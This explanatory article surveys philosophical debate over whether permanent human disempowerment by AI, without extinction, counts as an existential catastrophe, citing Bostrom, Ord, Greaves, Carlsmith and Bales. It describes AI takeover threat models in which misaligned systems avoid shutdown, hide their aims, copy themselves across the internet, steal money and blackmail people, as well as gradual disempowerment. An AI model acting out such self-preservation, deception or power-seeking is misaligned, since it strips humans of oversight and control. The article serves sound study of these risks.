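# Permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe without extinction

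## Existential catastrophe, AI takeover and loss of influence: the basic terms

Permanent human disempowerment is an outcome in which humans survive but never regain meaningful influence over how the world develops. Suppose AI systems took control a hundred years ago. People are healthy and have decent homes, and they all live on Earth. They choose their friends and raise their children, but they decide nothing beyond their own affairs. AI systems write the laws, direct industry and decide what happens to the rest of the solar system, and no vote, strike or revolt can change that.

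Many writers on AI risk put a world where people live comfortably but have permanently lost control of their future in the same category as human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats extinction as the most obvious way for humanity to lose its future, and lists getting stuck in a failed world as another. The case for this grouping is that if most of the value at stake lies in the long future, losing control of that future may be nearly as bad as extinction, even though comfortable people are plainly better off than dead ones.

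### Why the long future weighs so much

The best-known argument for that claim comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Nick Bostrom quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of its whole history.

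Bostrom estimates that the remainder would contain about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years. The figure is far larger if humanity expands into space. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Bostrom's lower bound for what it could support is 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience if future minds mostly run on computers. The endowment shrinks every year as galaxies recede out of reach, but Ord estimates the loss at only about one part in five billion a year, so there is little need to hurry to use it.

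If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for that billion years, and humans never left, they would live 10¹⁸ years in total. That is one part in 10¹⁶ of Bostrom's lower bound for the years biological humans could live across the accessible universe. Counted this way, almost all of humanity's potential is lost in the opening case, even if the people in it are perfectly comfortable.

In his count, Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person exists yet. Applied to the opening case, the count also assigns no value to whatever the AI systems do with the rest of the universe, which may be a mistake. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that if some other kind of entity replaced humans as the dominant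 species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new entities shared the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.

Because nobody knows which future will happen, these writers use expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A coin flip between a future worth 100 and a future worth nothing has an expected value of 50. Bostrom uses the idea to show how much a small change in risk could matter. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, saves an expected hundred million lives. Expected value can also collapse while everybody is alive and well, if an event makes the good futures very improbable.

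How persuasive these arguments are depends on a dispute in population ethics. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. Bostrom's enormous figures count in full on this view because every possible life counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist. Greaves notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction is on this view. The trillions of people who might be born in the future may not count at all.

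### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value, or potential, of humanity's long-term future, whether or not anyone dies. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. Philosophers disagree over the exact definition, but under the usual definitions the event doesn't have to look like a disaster. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* illustrates this with Ord's analogy of parents who choose not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may permanently limit the child's prospects.

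Humanity's potential is what humanity and its descendants could still achieve. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so people who changed themselves until they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens* would not lose any potential by that alone. Authors differ on whether potential means the best future still open or the expected one, and the two can differ greatly. A one-in-a-million chance that the AI systems in the opening case hand power back in the year 3000 would make the best future still open very good but barely improve the expected one.

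Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as who rules or which values prevail, becomes very unlikely ever to change. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation continues in a terrible form. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to permanently control the world and keeps most people in misery. The opening case is much milder, and a large part of the dispute is whether it also counts as an existential catastrophe.

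Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. One common account of how this could happen starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some actions and not others, so that it becomes good at bringing about whatever earns reward. Ord, in his chapter on AI, argues that human values are too complex to write down as a rule for reward and that researchers are not close to inferring them fully from behaviour, so the system would end up with a flawed copy of them. If it were very capable, it would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both would help it get more reward, and to hide this from humans who might interfere.

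If such systems succeed, the result is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. In one route Ord sketches, a system hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. From there it might develop new weapons or manipulate the leaders of major powers. None of these steps requires the system to kill everyone. Ord offers the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, and calls the stage involving weapons and world leaders more speculative than the rest.

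Humans could also lose influence without anybody seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a process in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. They argue that all three serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and workers' spending influences what the economy produces. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them represented, but it would have much less reason if it depended on taxes on AI profits. Firms that insist on close human oversight would probably lose out to firms that don't. These pressures would keep reducing human influence even if no AI system were trying to take power.

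The milder version of this scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is close to the opening case. People keep considerable wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks, and rapid growth hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The comfort of relative disempowerment might not last. Kulveit and colleagues think global disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction or something like it, since human flourishing takes substantial resources.

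### How disempowerment became a named outcome

The distinction between existential risk and extinction goes back to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which graded risks by how many people they affect and how badly. In this scheme, a risk is "terminal" if it annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom's examples include death and life imprisonment for a single person, and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is one that is terminal for humankind as a whole. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

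Bostrom divided the possible outcomes into four classes:

- Bangs, in which intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
- Crunches, in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, meaning a civilisation with capacities far beyond those of people today.
- Shrieks, in which a posthuman world arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
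- Whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation drifts slowly and irrevocably away from nearly everything of value.

Superintelligent AI appears in two of these classes. It causes a bang if its goals lead it to annihilate humankind, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals. Bostrom doesn't say whether any humans survive in the shriek, so his 2002 paper allows for the opening case without describing it.

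The distinction was slow to catch on. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom observed that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and argued that the other ways of failing were comparably serious. Ord's book then introduced the idea to general readers and explicitly applied it to AI. Ord wrote that if an AI system took control, humanity would have permanently ceded control over its future, and that this "could easily be an existential catastrophe" even without extinction. He did not claim that it certainly would be, and allowed that humanity might be lucky and end up with a good or decent outcome.

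A year later, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, made disempowerment a step in the argument. The report has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible to build AI systems that can plan and that understand how power works; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to above 10% in May 2022.

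None of the six premises mentions anyone dying. The sixth is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so a reader can accept the first five and reject that one. Carlsmith is worried about disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and he adds that he isn't assuming humans should always keep power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate steps in the argument.

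The idea of gradual disempowerment developed in parallel. Ord had mentioned the risk of a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, and Kulveit and colleagues cite several other forerunners. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe", and in 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described competing institutions that hand control to AI bit by bit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts gradual disempowerment with sudden takeover and criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a possible endpoint distinct from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Its definition requires that people have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it, which excludes mere dependence on AI and temporary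 handovers.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether humans lost power depends on what counts as power. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over humans, those that undermine people's power to get desirable things, and those that play the key role in determining humanity's future. The people in the opening case live under AI rule and have no part in shaping the future, but they can still get a fair amount of what they want.

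Bostrom's distinction depends on whether the loss is permanent. A brutal AI regime that people overthrow after thirty years would count as recoverable, like a ten-year Reich, even though it would treat people far worse from day to day than a gentle regime that never ends.

The third question is how much value the loss destroys. Knowing that humans have lost power for good doesn't settle it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports Bales's argument that disempowerment, in many senses of the word, could fall well short of existential catastrophe. The opening case answers the first two questions, since humans have lost power and cannot get it back, but it leaves this one open. Someone who holds the total view will want to know what the AI systems are doing with the other galaxies, while someone who holds a person-affecting view will probably ask first how the people on Earth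 are faring.

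## How definitions of existential catastrophe classify survival without influence

The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe measure how much of humanity's potential, or of the value of its future, an event destroys. None of them mentions who holds power. The people in the opening case have clearly lost power, but whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe depends on what they could otherwise have achieved and, on several definitions, on what the AI systems achieve in their place.

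### Lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The people in the opening case are alive, so only the second half can apply, and it is not obvious that it does. Bostrom calls an outcome crippling if it radically reduces people's chances of living the sort of life they aspire to. By that standard, they have lost little if they mostly want homes, friends and children, but nearly everything they hoped for if they want to govern themselves or settle other planets.

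In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to cover any risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will suffer "drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" that can never be undone. Greaves thinks this version is probably the most cited in the field.

The classification depends heavily on what counts as "desirable". Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nobody can tell which futures fall far short of the desirable without first knowing what is desirable. If what matters most is that people alive today get to enjoy a posthuman future, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would die first without a breakthrough in life extension. By the same standard, AI rulers who gave everyone now alive a long and splendid life would have destroyed very little of value, even if they never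 again let a human decide anything important.

In 2020, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Convergence Analysis reports that Ord leaves the threshold vague but says that very little potential may remain. An event can count even if there is a remote chance of recovery. It can also count if people keep a decent standard of living, because if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, merely locking in that state is an existential catastrophe. The opening case comes close to this, so on this reasoning it counts, provided that humans would otherwise have gone on to much greater things and that nothing the AI systems do makes up for the loss.

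### Where AI rule fits in the classifications

Bostrom's 2013 paper also replaced his 2002 categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four plainer classes. These depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
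- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin those prospects for good.

The opening case most closely matches flawed realisation, which corresponds roughly to the "shrieks" of the 2002 classification. It is not extinction, because the humans survive. It would look like permanent stagnation if one considered only the humans, who will never develop further, but the AI systems direct industry, control the rest of the solar system and may well reach technological maturity. Subsequent ruination would apply only if people had first built a mature and promising civilisation and then lost it to AI.

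AI rule counts as flawed realisation only if what the AI systems make of the universe is dismal, and the opening case doesn't specify whether it is. If they fill the galaxies with flourishing minds, AI rule doesn't belong in any of the four classes, even though humans are just as powerless.

Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation that is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value." According to the entry on dystopias at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he distinguishes three types by how many of a dystopia's inhabitants want it. In an undesired dystopia none do, in an enforced dystopia some do, and in a desired dystopia most do.

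AI rule could be any of Ord's three types of dystopia. Gradual disempowerment might produce an undesired dystopia if every firm and government would rather keep humans in charge but would be at a disadvantage if it alone did so. A takeover looks more like an enforced dystopia, provided the AI systems' wishes count. If people come to like being looked after, it is a desired dystopia. One of Ord's examples of this type, listed by Convergence Analysis, is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, without realising how much less valuable the machines are.

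Calling the opening case a terrible form of civilisation is odd, though, because the people in it live about as well as prosperous people do now. Their world has "little or no value" only compared with what humanity might have achieved, and many readers will not expect "dystopia" to mean that.

### Why Greaves prefers expected value

Greaves begins her survey with the simplest proposal, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. The definition should cover only premature extinction, since humanity will eventually die out however well things go, at the latest with the heat death of the universe. As Bostrom had argued, it also should not depend on species. It should not depend on place either, since people could leave an uninhabitable Earth for equally good settlements elsewhere. The revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is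 both intelligent and sentient.

Even the repaired version is too narrow, because it leaves out futures in which people survive but total welfare is massively lower. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, although most of the damage came when the regime took power.

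Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark, counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. If badness is measured by the value an event actually destroys, nobody can be certain at the time whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe. If the AI systems unexpectedly handed power back after two hundred years and humanity went on to flourish, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe.

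A definition based on actual value also counts some innocent events as existential catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change who is later born, and this may lead, through an unlikely chain of events, to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think this refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the tyranny, so it gives nobody a reason to avoid helping strangers.

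Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of expected value. They motivate this definition with the example of a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's 2013 definition does not clearly cover this case. People have the same reasons to avoid the regime as any other existential catastrophe, so excluding it seems wrong. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

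Under the expected-value definition, the regime is an existential catastrophe from the start, because most of the expected value is lost when it takes power. If the chance of escape later vanishes, the loss of most of the remaining expected value is a second existential catastrophe. Likewise, the AI takeover in the opening case could have been an existential catastrophe a hundred years ago, even if people still had some hope of reversing it.

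Expected value depends on which probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning those that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a given time. Two people with different evidence about how AI systems would behave could then disagree about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, and both could be right relative to their own evidence. Greaves adds that if the same evidence permits more than one reasonable set of probabilities, the claim that an unaligned AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe may be true on some sets and false on others.

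She also wants the event to cause the fall in expected value, not just reveal it. This matters for gradual disempowerment, which people might notice only long after they could have stopped it. Discovering it would make the future look far worse, but the catastrophe would already have happened. People living in the opening case face a similar problem. They have always known about the takeover, so it doesn't change their probabilities. To get a sensible verdict, they have to use the probabilities from before it happened.

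Bostrom and Ord both use the word "potential" in their definitions of existential catastrophe, and Greaves considers three things it might mean. One is the value of the best future that remains possible, but hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Likewise, if AI systems had taken power, a one-in-a-million chance that they would hand it back would preserve humanity's potential almost intact.

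Potential could also mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity took the best possible course of action. On this reading, a society undergoing gradual disempowerment would keep its potential as long as people could reverse the process by acting together, even if everyone could see they wouldn't. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to take the best course.

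The remaining option is to weight the possible futures by how likely they are, which makes potential the same as expected value. Greaves says that her case for this is not conclusive. Convergence Analysis notes that Ord deliberately leaves open exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He is therefore not committed to Greaves's reading.

### How large a loss counts

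Greaves states the test as an inequality. Let V be the expected value of the future before an event, V(C) its expected value if the event happens, and V(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction below one. In words, the event must cost more than a fraction α of what extinction would cost. Greaves remarks that 90% would be a natural choice for α but that 50% would also be reasonable. She regards this vagueness as a good thing, since the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent.

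Suppose that the expected future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A disempowered future worth 5 is a loss of 95, which counts as an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. A disempowered future worth 20 is a loss of 80, which counts only at the 50% threshold. On this scale, a disempowered future must be worth less than 50 to count at the lower threshold and less than 10 to count at the higher one. The choice of zero point doesn't affect these results, because if every figure were 30 higher, the loss in the second example would still be 80 out of 100.

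The figure of 20 could be an average of very different futures. There might be an 80% chance that the AI systems do almost nothing worthwhile with the universe, giving a future worth 2, and a 20% chance that they build something nearly as good as humans would have, worth 92. The average is 1.6 + 18.4 = 20. By expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one, whichever future follows. By actual value, it is an existential catastrophe at both thresholds if the future turns out to be worth 2, and at neither if it turns out to be worth 92.

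Ord's wording suggests a high threshold, since a world that keeps 40% of its potential has not lost almost all of it. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential, and it proposes the term "non-existential trajectory changes" for smaller lasting losses. Those losses can still be important, since the disempowered future worth 40 in the example above has lost more than half of the value at stake.

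The test also assumes that extinction would be very bad. Greaves acknowledges this and notes that some views in population ethics, and views that strongly prioritize reducing suffering, may imply otherwise. If extinction involved no loss of value, the right-hand side of the inequality would be zero, and any loss at all would be an existential catastrophe. She suggests that people with such views look for another benchmark, but doesn't propose one. Many of them will still want one, because they may think a permanent tyranny would be terrible even if extinction would not be.

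### Powerlessness without catastrophe

The inequality has no term for who is in charge. If AI systems took over, kept humans comfortable and powerless forever, and built a civilisation worth 95, the loss would be 5, and the takeover would not be an existential catastrophe at any threshold Greaves considers. If the AI civilisation were worth 250, the takeover would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases expected value.

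Greaves credits Adam Bales with discussion of a more extreme case, in which AI without feelings takes over and humanity dies out. Even this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create many other beings with very good lives.

A definition in terms of value therefore cannot by itself make disempowerment an existential catastrophe. It needs a further premise about what the AI systems would do, or about how much it matters that humans direct their own future. The second kind of premise is compatible with these definitions, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, and Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than well-being could count. Someone would have to argue that, say, 60 of the 100 points depend on humans steering their own future, but if that were true, permanent disempowerment would pass the 50% threshold unless the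 AI systems did better with the other 40 than humans would have.

### Whose potential counts

The same definition can classify an AI takeover differently depending on whether the AI systems belong to the group whose potential is at stake. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. An AI system built on Earth is intelligent and originates there, so if it also counts as life, Earth-originating intelligent life would still control its own future after an AI takeover. The takeover would then be an existential catastrophe only if that future were undesirable.

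Greaves points out that by "humanity" Ord means something close to Bostrom's longer phrase. Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. He focuses on humans because they are the only such beings we know of. An AI ruler that could consider a moral argument and change course might therefore be part of humanity in Ord's sense, but a ruthless optimiser would not be.

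Greaves reads "humanity" as Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. An AI ruler that felt pleasure and pain but ignored every moral argument would belong to humanity on her reading but not on Ord's. She also measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct now. This measure leaves out the pleasures of aliens we never meet but counts any value that AI systems might one day create, since those systems would never exist if people died out before building them.

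A reader who finds this too generous to the AI systems could add a condition about consent. When Convergence Analysis discusses extinction, it sets aside cases where a "descendant" replaces humanity and we would be happy with that. The rulers in the opening case would probably fail this condition, since a takeover goes against the intentions of the people who built the systems. But if someone would be glad, on reflection, to have such successors even if they took over by force, the condition might not exclude them.

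### Disempowerment as a separate endpoint

A writer can avoid these difficulties by putting permanent disempowerment on the list of existential outcomes directly. The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does this. In its notation the existential event is

E = E(bio) ∪ E(civ) ∪ E(agency),

which means that at least one of human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment occurs. The opening case belongs to E(agency) straight away, and nobody needs to know what is happening in the other galaxies.

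Greaves described this kind of move in 2023 and called it "going descriptive". A writer replaces a word like "value" with a description of the cases they think matter most. This can direct attention to the important cases, and it may help in scientific settings that discourage value judgements. But the writer still has to make value judgements to choose the cases. Someone who expects AI successors to create a wonderful future will think that permanent disempowerment should not be included.

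The 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* still partly ties existential catastrophe to value. It calls disempowerment existential only if the loss is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and acknowledges that this involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Its formula, however, includes every case of permanent disempowerment. If AI systems create great value while humans remain powerless, the definition and the formula could classify this case differently. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with extinction, which it classes as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects end with the species. Anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification.

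The paper represents human agency as a number from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence), but it offers no way to measure agency and does not specify how the influence is distributed. If AI systems obeyed ten people and ignored everyone else, the number alone would not show whether humanity was still in power.

Separate endpoints make it harder to overlook disempowerment when estimating risk. A forecaster might multiply the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster by the chance that humanity fails to come through it. The paper points out that this omits existential outcomes that involve no such disaster, which might include gradual disempowerment. It also warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint, since the three are not independent. If those chances were 90%, 80% and 70%, the product would be about 50%, but the true chance of avoiding all three could be between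 40% and 70%.

People who agree about what will happen can still give different risk estimates if they define existential catastrophe differently. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 10% chance of permanent disempowerment, and that in half of those cases the AI systems will create a future as good as any that humans would have made. If neither expects any other kind of existential catastrophe, the one who counts all permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophe will report a 10% risk, and the one who judges by how much value is lost will report at most 5%. Carlsmith's argument makes the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe a separate premise from the prediction that it will happen.

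## What it means for humanity to lose power

People can be powerful in one sense and powerless in another, so it isn't obvious what would count as humanity losing power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would lose power as a result. Most earlier writing on AI takeover focused on whether AI systems could seize power and paid much less attention to what would follow for humans. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility is serious enough to work through.

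### Power to do things and power over people

Bales uses "AI empowerment" to mean that AI systems acquire things such as money, factories and energy technology, which help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. This is power to do things, as distinct from power over a person, which is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do things, and so do the patients, who are now well enough to get on with their lives.

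Power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and it is for their benefit. Bales therefore counts power over people as disempowering only when it is illegitimate, and calls this domination. The other two kinds of disempowerment he describes are incapacitation, when people lose the capacity to build good lives, and disenfranchisement, when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

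In these terms, the people in the opening case are disenfranchised and probably dominated, but hardly incapacitated. Bales is mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the powerful could ignore people's interests or act against them. Nothing in the opening case would stop the AI systems from doing either. Whether kind rulers would still count as dominating people is disputed.

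### From powerful AI to powerless humans

Bales distinguishes power over others, which one party can gain only if another loses power, from power to do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that the second kind is useful for almost any goal. It therefore doesn't follow that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. That conclusion requires a further step, and Bales considers two ways to supply it.

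AI systems might seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off or building rivals. This needn't ruin anyone's life, since an AI system could hire people, and it might be enough to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. The danger is greater if the systems have what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. For example, a system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more labour and might treat even slight human interference as a threat, whereas one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would have little use for controlling the world.

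This argument works only if AI capabilities fall within a certain range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems can't control people, and stronger ones may not need human labour or be threatened by human anger. If capabilities improve gradually, AI systems should pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need to do so. Bales adds that even if the zone exists, the systems might leave people alone after passing through it.

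Force would also have to work better than trade for an AI system. People could retaliate against a system that attacked them, using the AI systems they still controlled or allying with its rivals, so it might do better to buy what it wanted. Trade can also be a means of control, as critics of China's Belt and Road lending argue, but anyone who argues that AI could disempower people this way has to explain how economic ties would turn into control.

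The other possibility is that AI systems take the resources people need without controlling anyone. This doesn't depend on a Goldilocks zone, since a system can have a use for land and energy however little it needs or fears humans. It does depend on how much the systems' goals require. A system with modest goals would need only modest resources, but a large number of such systems could still exhaust the world's resources. At the other extreme, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that human bodies are also made of atoms that an AI system could use for something else.

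Bales ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment draws on. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of these will have broadly scoped goals, humans won't control the goals well enough to make them good for people, and seeking power will serve those goals. Three are about means: these systems will be much more capable than humans at many relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them a lot of power. The last three are about circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gain power in ways that take it from others.

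Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, and wouldn't be certain even if they were. Multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake, because the argument from resources doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone or on any use of force against people. Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky's strong assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

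Bales sets aside the possibility that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* includes it by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humans can lose control without AI systems gaining it. If thousands of automated logistics systems kept disrupting one another, people might no longer be able to feed a city reliably, even though no system ruled the city.

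### A parliament that still votes

A parliament in a country with fair elections could keep its formal authority but lose effective control. It would still debate and vote as it always has, but AI systems would draft its bills, interpret its laws and run the agencies that carry them out. Its members wouldn't be able to follow how any of this worked. When they voted for a change, the agencies would often carry on much as before, and nobody could run the country without the AI systems.

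Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and even what the law already is. Oversight boards still exist, but they may need more AI to check the AI. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, pointed to a human precedent in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act.

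Parliaments already pass laws that most of their members couldn't administer. A parliament that delegated work to AI systems its members didn't understand would likewise still be in charge if it could replace those systems without bringing the country to a halt. But it would have lost much of its power if it couldn't switch them off without cutting off the water supply, even if its members understood them perfectly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists three things that can keep people in charge when they delegate: effective decision rights, replacements for the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

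Disempowerment is hard to measure. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes, people wouldn't necessarily be disempowered if they all used AI to write all of their code. It also matters which decisions people have handed over. For example, a parliament loses much less power by giving up control of bus timetables than by giving up the decision about whether to have public buses.

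How much power people have does not determine how well they live. AI systems might run hospitals far better than ministers did, and citizens would then live longer despite having less power. Evidence that people are thriving therefore does not show that they are in charge. A parliament with full control can also vote for a disastrous war.

Having more resources does not necessarily mean having more influence. Suppose a parliament's budget starts at 40% of the economy and then doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The parliament can buy twice as much as before, but its share has fallen to 0.8%. The doubling may be what matters if it wants to build hospitals, but its share matters much more if it wants to outbid AI-run firms for land or influence what the economy as a whole produces. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous cultures in North America, many of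 which are in some ways more expressive than ever, helped by digital media and stronger links between tribes, yet are marginal within modern states.

### One human in charge

Suppose one person uses obedient AI systems to take over the world and rules it alone. More than eight billion people then have no say, and are about as powerless as the people in the opening case. But humanity is still not disenfranchised on Bales's definition. It would be disenfranchised only if no process in which humans play a central role decided where civilisation goes, and Bales expressly counts the "dictatorial whims of a single human" as such a process.

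Bales does recognise that such a dictator would disempower all the other humans. The verdicts differ because "humanity has power" can mean that some human has it or that people in general do. In some cases, nobody has it. *Human empowerment in an AI society* separates regimes that concentrate power among a few people from situations where everyone is stuck in an arrangement that none of them wanted. If every firm replaced its staff with AI only because its competitors had done so, the owners might be no more able than the staff to stop it.

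A human dictator would not clearly be better than AI rule. In the self-described rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) suggests that future AI systems would plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human, partly because humans fall far short of those standards. This claim is about how well each would rule, so someone could accept it and still hold that only AI rule disempowers humanity as a species.

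If AI rule is bad because people have no say in their future, human dictatorship is bad for the same reason. Appointing a dictator would solve the problem if it were just that no human is in charge, but most people would find that solution strange. The worry about disempowerment therefore seems to be at least partly about how widely humans share power, which a species-level definition like Bales's doesn't capture.

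### Whether most people have any power to lose

Most people are a long way from steering civilisation already. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that gradual disempowerment is roughly what almost everyone has always lived with, so that a change of rulers might make little difference to them. The argument has five main premises:

1. A typical person has almost no influence on the economy, politics, technology or culture. If they quit their job, somebody similar will take it, and their purchases and their vote change practically nothing.
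2. This has been normal throughout history, and even the powerful are powerful only in places. A technology billionaire may influence which products exist but has little influence on the world economy.
3. Most people are reasonably happy anyway. They find meaning in family, work and hobbies, and have no wish to direct the course of history.
4. AI would mainly replace the people who already make the big decisions. For someone with no influence on science, it matters little whether the scientists are humans in a university or AI systems in a data centre.
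5. If people still receive part of what the economy produces, through investments or redistribution, AI-driven growth could make them much better off.

Millidge accepts that disempowerment would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but doubts that most people live their lives from that viewpoint. Millidge also argues that the universe is so vast that even a tiny share of it could make humans rich.

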